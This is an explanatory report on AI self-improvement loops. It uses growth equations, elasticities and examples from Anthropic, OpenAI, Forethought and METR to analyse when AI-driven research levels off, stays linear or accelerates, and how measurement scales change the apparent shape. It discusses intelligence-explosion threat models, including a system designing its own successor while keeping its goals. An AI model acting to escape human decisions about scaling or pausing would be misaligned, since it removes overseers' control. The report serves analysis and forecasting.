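# Sublinear, linear and superlinear self-improvement in AI, and why a linear path may be unstable

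## What is a self-improvement loop, and what paths can it take?

A self-improvement loop is a process in which more capable AI systems help people and machines improve those systems faster. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it remained theoretical for most of the time since, because no AI system could do much useful work on AI. Today the leading AI companies use their models for a large share of the programming and experimenting that goes into the next models, so some version of the loop exists. It is still unclear whether capability will level off, rise steadily or accelerate. That depends on how much a better system helps with research and how much harder each new gain is to find.

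*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, describes a test the company runs each time it releases a Claude model. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Applying the same skill to Anthropic's real training code would complete a self-improvement loop. Faster code would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, they would use what worked to build the next Claude, and that model should be better at speeding up code.

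In the full cycle at an AI company, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it, researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. Coding agents, models that write and run programs over long stretches, now help with much of this. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reports that as early as February 2026, OpenAI presented its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having helped to engineer itself. The loop also includes the chips and the people at OpenAI, who still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

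### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that such a loop would run away. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

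Everything before the last sentence is hard to fault, given the definition, but the last sentence needs a further premise. Being able to design a better machine does not guarantee that the improvement will be large, or that the next one will be as large.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the gap. Suppose the first generation gains 10 points of capability, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before it. The table shows the total gain for three multiples.

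| Generations | Each gain 0.9 times the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 65 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 88 | 200 | 573 |
| 40 | 99 | 400 | 4,426 |

With a multiple of 0.9, every generation designs a better successor, as Good supposed, but the total never passes 100, because the endless sum 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … comes to 10 / (1 − 0.9). The totals in the other two columns grow without limit. By the twentieth generation, a single step adds 1.4 points with a multiple of 0.9, 10 points with a multiple of 1 and 61 points with a multiple of 1.1, even though the smallest and largest multiples are each only 0.1 away from 1.

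If each generation takes the same time, these columns show a sublinear, a linear and a superlinear path. Gains per unit of time shrink on a sublinear path, stay equal on a linear path and grow on a superlinear path. A sublinear path need not have a ceiling. If the gains were 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the generation number), the total after 20 generations would be about 36, well below the 88 in the table, but it would eventually pass 100, after roughly 12,000 generations.

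The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010 as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes it in a collection of definitions and claims. Whether the thesis is true is an empirical question about AI research that Good's definition cannot settle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could fail: ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of some input that intelligent machines cannot replace.

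### The comparison with a chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the problem with a nuclear chain reaction, where the same kind of ratio decides the outcome. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before and the reaction dies out, while if k is above 1, the neutrons multiply. The number of neutrons in a generation corresponds to the size of a single gain in the table, and the running total of neutrons corresponds to the running total of points.

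On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. The neutron level rose after each pull and then settled, until one more pull raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the pile down.

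Yudkowsky describes an AI scenario for each range of k: a "fizzle" well below 1; a "combustion" slightly above 1, in which AI feeds into familiar exponential economic growth; and an "explosion" far above 1. He also warns that he is not arguing by analogy, and his caution is justified. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile go critical, but nobody can make an equivalent calculation for AI research. An AI system may also look for a way around an obstacle, which a pile of bricks cannot do. The comparison explains why a ratio near 1 matters so much, but it isn't evidence about what the ratio is for AI.

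### Why "recursive self-improvement" misleads

In public discussion, people usually call the loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they often mean different things by it. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham distinguish three uses of the term.

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback in which more capable models help improve models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for example, defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Whitfill and Cunningham place the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert in this group. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last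 and friction does not cancel the gains. The strictest definitions require full automation. Anthropic defines RSI as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, gives news readers much the same definition. OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree, writing of both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI".

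People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether RSI has begun, because they define it differently. When Scribner wrote in September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI led about 26% of its research and development work, which counts as RSI under Willison's definition but not under Anthropic's own.

Each definition also has its own problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Full automation is a clearer criterion, but it concerns who does the work, and the path depends on how much the work yields. A company with no human researchers could have a multiple of 0.9 and level off, but one in which people still choose every research direction could have a multiple of 1.1. Anthropic describes a future like the second case, with compounding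 gains while humans set directions and judge results. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whom Cunningham quotes, distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" RSI, in which the productivity of AI labs speeds up and compounds.

Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s, meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not merely its performance at tasks, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Little published work meets that standard. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 systems and finds that the procedure for making improvements is almost always a fixed program, which the loop does not improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reaches a similar result from 1,250 papers. Nearly all of them study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement,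 in which a system gets better against a fixed outside test and people audit the outcome. Open-ended RSI, in which a system also changes the test or the improvement procedure, is rare. Both surveys rely on published work, though, and Chen and colleagues note that practice inside the frontier labs is visible only through what the labs choose to publish.

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two versions of self-improvement. In the "easy" version, AIs replace human AI researchers and build other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, one system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The evidence from AI companies is about successor systems, and the loop can run this way without any single system surviving the process.

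From here on, this report uses "self-improvement loop" for every case in which AI capability feeds back into AI progress, with or without people in the loop, and "RSI" only where a source uses it. It calls the strong case "self-sustaining acceleration", the term Cunningham and colleagues prefer. In that case, the loop alone raises the growth rate, while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The definition holds these inputs fixed because AI companies keep adding chips and staff, which can accelerate progress even when the loop is weak.

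### Two meanings of "linear"

Lambert writes in Interconnects that he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", meaning equal gains in equal times. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses "linear" in the same sense when it contrasts a "linear succession of improvements" with steps that keep growing.

Other authors call self-improvement linear when the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, so a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. Plotting the rate of improvement against capability gives a straight line, but capability grows exponentially over time.

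Suppose the first system starts with 100 points of capability and each generation adds a tenth of what it has. The gains are 10, then 11, then 12.1, and they total 573 after 20 generations, as the right-hand column of the table shows. An author thinking of returns would call this series "linear" because each gain is proportional to current capability, while one thinking of the path would call it superlinear because the gains keep growing.

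Chalmers's thesis can be read in two ways. In a 2012 version that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose a system of 100 points designs one of 110, which is 10 points, or 10 per cent, better. The new system will then design one of 120 if δ is a number of points, which makes the path linear, or one of 121 if δ is a percentage, which makes the path exponential.

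In this report, a "linear path" means equal gains in equal times on a stated measure of capability. "Proportional returns" means that the rate of improvement is proportional to capability. In the usual growth equation, the exponent is 0 for a linear path and 1 for proportional returns.

Economists often draw the dividing line at exponential growth, which can mislead readers who are thinking of a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues classify paths by how the percentage growth rate changes as technology advances. They describe a falling rate as "fizzling out", while a constant rate is exponential growth and a rising rate is self-sustaining acceleration. On a linear path the rate keeps falling, because a gain of 10 points is 10 per cent of 100 but only 5 per cent of 200. By their classification, steady linear progress is therefore a form of fizzling out. The 1.1 column has a constant growth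 rate, so it is exactly on the border and does not count as self-sustaining acceleration.

### Speed and shape

The shape of a path does not depend on how fast the loop runs. Suppose two loops each gain 10 points on their first pass. One has a multiple of 0.9 and runs every month, and the other has a multiple of 1.1 and runs once a year. After a year, the monthly loop has gained 72 points and the yearly loop 10. The monthly loop's gains are already shrinking, but an observer would take it for the explosive one because it is so far ahead. The yearly loop overtakes it in the eighth year.

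The difference here is the generation time, the time from an improvement to a successor that uses it. In Fermi's pile, the generation time determined whether the reaction grew slowly or disastrously fast. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. Growth therefore depended on these delayed neutrons, which slowed it to one doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would still have been exponential, but 1,200 times faster.

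The shape of the path can also change if some generations take longer than others. Suppose every generation gains exactly 10 points, but better models speed up the research, so the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty generations then take under nine years instead of twenty. The path is linear when measured by generation but superlinear when measured by time, so "equal gains" has to mean equal gains in equal times.

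*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Anthropic's own safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already passed it. But the pace can double once and then stay constant, so that progress continues linearly at the new rate. Cotra distinguishes the doubling from her more alarming extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, which she makes conditional on the acceleration compounding.

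Outsiders can easily miss even a change in the speed of improvement. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and sees only two very fast cars. The shape of the path is even harder to detect, because it takes at least two successive gains to see whether they are growing, and more than two if the measurements are noisy. After five generations, the three columns in the table are at 41, 50 and 61, so a measurement error of ten points would be enough to confuse any column with its neighbour.

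## Which equations produce each path?

The multiples of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 described a loop one generation at a time. Most researchers who model self-improvement treat progress as continuous instead, and let the speed of improvement depend on the current level of capability:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability on some chosen scale and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed of improvement, in units of capability per year. The constant k is that speed when A is 1. The exponent p describes how capability affects the speed of improvement. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so a system twice as capable improves at half the speed if p is −1, the same speed if p is 0 and twice the speed if p is 1.

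If A starts at 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)), except at p = 1, where it is the exponential e^(kt). The table shows the results for k = 1 per year.

| p | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Gain per year | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 | shrinks | falls |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | constant | falls |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | grows | falls |
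| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 29 | grows | falls |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | grows | constant |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 165 | grows | rises |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | grows | rises |

The table has two borders. The first is at p = 0, where the path is linear; lower values make it sublinear and higher values make it superlinear. The second is at p = 1, above which the percentage growth rate rises over time instead of falling. Paths with p between 0 and 1 are superlinear but slower than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives examples near both ends of this range. With p = 0.001, capability grows roughly as t^1.001, which is almost a straight line. With p = 0.999, it grows roughly as t^1000, though any exponential eventually overtakes it.

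The rows for p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 differ by about 10% after one year and by a factor of nearly six after four years.

When p is above 1, A passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is the end of year five for p = 1.2 and the end of year ten for p = 1.1. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Forethought calls this singular growth, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Researchers who use such equations expect them to stop fitting before that date. How far capability climbs before then is what matters in practice.

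A faster pace does not change the shape of the path, as with the monthly and yearly loops. Doubling k halves every waiting time, so the system with p = 1.2 would reach 3,125 after two years. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds the same in a more complex model, where more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies its own gains.

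### Where the exponent comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same opposing forces in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, without using an exponent. In his formula, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

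If AI does all the work, optimisation power rises in proportion to A. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the speed of improvement is proportional to A and p is 1. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to A, the two cancel and the path is linear. If it rises with the square of A, p is −1. The formula helps classify arguments about AI progress, but it cannot settle them because Bostrom did not define intelligence in a measurable way.

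Growth economics offers a version whose parts are easier to estimate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a fault in earlier models, which implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a higher percentage rate. The record of the industrialised countries did not fit. In the notation that AI researchers now use, the repaired equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

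A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may pursue the same idea or get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is a 52% increase instead of 100%.

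The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The percentage growth rate is δL^λ / A^β, so with β = 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate from the same researchers by 29%. They still gain more in absolute terms each year, because the lower rate applies to twice the level of technology.

If the number of researchers is constant, Jones's equation is the power law with p = 1 − β. Technology then follows a linear path if β is exactly 1, a sublinear path if β is above 1, and a superlinear path with a falling percentage growth rate if β is below 1. Sustained exponential growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising. If it rises by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times n per cent a year. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on factors set outside the model, such as population growth.

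The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. In steady growth, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of technology. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so if research effort grows by 10% a year, technology grows by 12% a year.

### Letting AI supply the labour

To apply the equation to self-improvement, modellers usually let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. They then assume that AI can do research as well as people can. A fixed stock of computing power, C, can run twice as many AI researchers once efficiency has doubled, so the research labour is:

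L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C do not change, the constant δC^λ takes the place of k. The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the percentage growth rate by 52%. Ideas also get harder to find, which then cuts the rate by 29%. Overall, the rate rises by about 7% with every doubling, and p is 1.1. If duplication is worse, with λ = 0.4, the extra researchers raise the rate by only 32%. After the same 29% cut, the rate falls by about 7% with every doubling, r is 0.8 and p is 0.9. In the table, the first case reaches 165 after four years and the second reaches 29.

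The return to research, r, determines whether the exponent p is above or below 1, but its distance from 1 also depends on β, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but p would be 1.01. With k = 1, the solution would then reach infinity after a hundred years instead of ten.

A linear path requires much steeper diminishing returns than those at the r = 1 border. It requires p = 0, so β must equal exactly 1 + λ. With λ = 0.6, that means β = 1.6 and r = 0.375. Because λ cannot exceed 1, r cannot exceed one half on a linear path. If r is 0.8, for example, AI research labour alone cannot sustain exponential growth, but r is still too high for a linear path.

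*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. The first three rows below come from Forethought, and the fourth follows from the same rules.

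| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Resulting path | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | passes every finite level within 8 months | 1.4 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | exponential | 1 |
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | superlinear, with a falling percentage rate | 0.4 |
| 2, 8, 32 | 2, 4, 8 | linear | 0 |

Forethought calls the third case a "fizzle" because every doubling takes longer than the last. The gain per month still grows, from 0.5 in the first doubling to 0.67 in the second and 0.89 in the third. The path would be linear if the number of papers needed quadrupled with each doubling. A fizzle can also be fast. In another Forethought example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year.

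The assumption L = CA keeps the algebra short, but it has been criticised as both too generous and too conservative. Forethought's 2026 paper describes the result as an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming cleverer, so the paper treats the model as something like a lower bound.

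In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the model is too generous because it measures all research labour with a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

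This model has two returns to research, and progress accelerates with chips and staff held fixed only if both are above 1. The return on efficiency is λη/β, where η is the percentage by which AI output per chip rises when technology improves by 1%. The return on capability is λμ/((1 − σ)β), where μ is the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another.

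Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1, which gives an efficiency return of 1.2, as before. Let σ be 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, and let μ be 0.3, chosen only for illustration. The capability return is then 0.92, and percentage growth eventually slows even though the efficiency return is above 1. More copies of the same AI help only for a while, because there are tasks that none of them can do. Increasing the number of tasks the AI can do is not enough on its own either, because the same chips are then spread more thinly over those tasks.

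Tadepalli's condition seems more realistic than testing r alone. It requires only that the human share of research shrink fast enough, not that research become fully automatic, but using it means estimating two more numbers.

### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that uses elasticities and does not depend on a particular equation. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In the power law, the exponent p is an elasticity, because a 1% rise in A raises the speed of improvement by p per cent.

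Their method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects, and an elasticity on each arrow. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The strength of the whole system is the sum of the strengths of all the loops that lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves. This sum is the equivalent of p, so there is self-sustaining acceleration if it is above 1.

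Jones's equation has one feedback loop, in which higher efficiency changes how hard the next gain is. The loop's elasticity is 1 − β, or 0.5 in the examples above. Because this is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls when the research staff is fixed.

AI assistance adds a second loop, in which efficiency raises AI capability and capability speeds up research. Suppose 1% more efficiency yields 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.75%. The product is 0.6, and adding the first loop's 0.5 gives 1.1. If 1% more capability speeds up research by only 0.5%, the product is 0.4 and the sum is 0.9. The sums 1.1 and 0.9 are the same exponents as before, but researchers could try to measure each link behind them separately. A linear path needs a sum of exactly 0, so the growing difficulty of research would have to cancel all the help from AI.

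Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into a product of three terms: the return to research, the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1, so a return to research above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration. Under the assumption L = CA, research effort rises by 1% when efficiency rises by 1%, but it may rise by less while people still do part of the work or experiments need scarce chips. If it rises by 0.7%, a return to research of 1.2 gives a product of 0.84, and the percentage growth rate falls. Effort would have to rise by at least 0.83% to keep the growth rate steady.

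Burtsev independently arrives at a closely related threshold for a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics. This number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of the boost that survives testing and integration into a successor, and divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. If efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale, L = CA, and the exponents are those in Jones's equation, the number equals λ/β, the return to research.

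### Loops through money and through other laboratories

The condition becomes more complicated when other quantities accumulate alongside efficiency. Better AI can earn revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI better. This loop can run without new algorithms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for the general case, in which progress in each of several research fields helps the others and the economy funds them all. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

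When several quantities accumulate, each may feed the others, so adding up the loops for one of them is no longer enough. The modellers instead put all the elasticities in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the strength of the whole network and has the same threshold of 1.

Burtsev uses a matrix of reproduction numbers to analyse a simple case in which two AI companies learn from each other. Suppose a gain of one unit at either company leads to a further 0.8 units at the same company and 0.3 at the other. Alone, each company has a reproduction number of 0.8, and its gains die away. But if both gain one unit, each then gains 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from its rival's, or 1.1 in total, so together they are above the threshold of 1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

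Weak loops can matter for the same reason. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produced singular growth within six years. The simulation includes the economic loop, so it doesn't show what software research could do with a fixed stock of chips.

### What constant exponents leave out

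There is a case for treating λ and β as constants. If researchers find the easy ideas first and each idea improves software by some percentage, each doubling of effort should yield about the same number of doublings of efficiency. Forethought's 2025 paper also cites experience curves, in which production costs fall by a similar percentage with every doubling of cumulative output. This pattern has held for transistors and solar panels for decades and over several orders of magnitude. But most of this evidence concerns manufacturing or whole economies, and Forethought lists the relation between effort and efficiency among the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if mistaken.

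If the exponent is constant, capability never levels off. Even with p = −999, it grows roughly as t^0.001 and eventually passes any level. A path with a ceiling needs a different equation, the simplest being the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. If K is 100 and A starts at 1, the second term is tiny at first and growth looks exponential. The local exponent, meaning the elasticity at the current level, starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.67 when A reaches 25, to 0 at 50 and to −2 at 75. The path is therefore superlinear below 50, sublinear above it, and linear only at the instant it crosses 50. Someone who measured progress near that point and assumed a constant exponent would forecast linear improvement without end.

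A loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. In Burtsev's example, capability (x) is 0 today and the current research approach has a limit of 1. Research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), so the rate is 2 now, 4 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.8. If the feedback gain stays at 5, an illustrative figure, the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at x = 0.6 and 0.5 at x = 0.8. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another run. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and expect elasticities to change because some inputs to research will become bottlenecks.

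Constant exponents also make finite-time infinities look more common than they need be. In the power law, A becomes infinite in finite time for any p above 1. Forethought's 2026 paper shows that this result depends on choosing a power law. Under dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date.

The local exponent of this equation is 1 + 1/log A, with the natural logarithm, so it is always above 1 but falls slowly towards 1 as A grows. When A is about 22,000, the exponent is 1.1. If time is in years, an analyst who measured the exponent exactly at that moment and assumed it would stay constant would predict infinite capability one year later. The equation itself gives about 640 billion.

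Another doubt concerns the constant λ. With λ = 0.6, a tenfold rise in the number of researchers speeds up progress fourfold, and a millionfold rise speeds it up about 4,000-fold. The equation sets no limit on this speedup, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps must wait for others.

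Estimates of λ come from a time when the number of human researchers grew fairly slowly. AI could multiply research labour far faster, so the outcome depends on how quickly laboratories learn to divide work among many researchers and combine the results. Trammell finds that the standard condition still holds if this ability improves as fast as research labour grows. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, a return to research above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, although a return below 1 still rules one out.

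For these reasons, Forethought's 2026 paper treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. How the loop behaves far from today's level depends on the whole relation between A and dA/dt, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already passed through. The paper recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes over time, since a falling value of 1.1 may soon drop below 1 and a rising value of 0.9 may soon exceed it.

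## Does the shape depend on how capability is measured?

The shape of the path described by dA/dt = kA^p depends on what A measures. Two people can agree on every fact about a system's history, yet one can plot a straight line and the other an exponential because they use different scales.

### One history on three scales

Chess is a simple case. Players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. According to Forethought's 2026 paper, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which statisticians call a player's strength. A player with twice another's strength has two-to-one odds of beating them.

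Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year. Ignoring draws, its record would look like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Wins per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 909 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 990 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 999 |

The path is linear in Elo, exponential in odds and sublinear in wins, which cannot exceed 1,000. Forethought points out that chess programs have improved linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed player. Some papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs have improved "only linearly", which is the trend in Elo.

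In general, if a measure A grows exponentially, dA/dt = kA. Let B be the natural logarithm of A. A small change in A changes B by 1/A times as much, so dB/dt = (1/A) × kA = k. The exponent p is 1 if we measure capability by A and 0 if we measure it by B, even though the system is the same.

Milder changes of scale can also bend a straight line. If A follows a linear path, its square has an exponent of 0.5 and its square root an exponent of −1. A straight line is sure to stay straight only if the two scales differ just in unit, zero point or both, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. A claim of linear progress therefore needs a scale whose steps are equal in some meaningful sense. A claim of exponential progress also needs a meaningful zero, because percentage growth depends on where zero is.

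### What a straight line would mean on the measures in use

Algorithmic efficiency has a meaningful zero and a physical interpretation. On a linear path, it would rise from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 over equal periods, and the computing power needed for the same capability would fall to a half, a third and a quarter of the original. Researchers usually report efficiency gains as a factor per year, and a constant factor means exponential growth.

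Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That total could reflect a gain of about 2.5 times every year, or a linear path with a hundredfold gain in the first year and only 17% in the last. Telling the two apart requires measurements from the years in between.

An efficiency figure also depends on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training has grown about 1.5 times a year for small runs but 2.5 times a year for the largest. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from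 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. As long as A stays at or above 100, efficiency could follow any path without changing capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability more directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a computer can search for the capabilities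 and difficulties that best fit all the scores together.

Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on such a benchmark by about 2.7. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale of odds, like Elo, and a straight line on it means the odds of success on any given benchmark grow by a constant factor each year.

Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 on its index to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equal spacing depends on the assumed S-curve, and a different curve could space the models differently. The zero is arbitrary because Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. The scores therefore don't imply that GPT-5 was 15% more capable, and a percentage growth rate for the index would not be meaningful.

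METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

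Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons, which means a constant doubling time. They found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. On an ordinary chart, a straight line would mean that models gain the same number of minutes every year.

Much the same history of AI progress can look steady and manageable when measured by the ECI, but explosive when measured by the time horizon. On the scale that Ho and colleagues originally used for the ECI, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. They found that a model's time horizon is approximately exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its score on that scale. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year.

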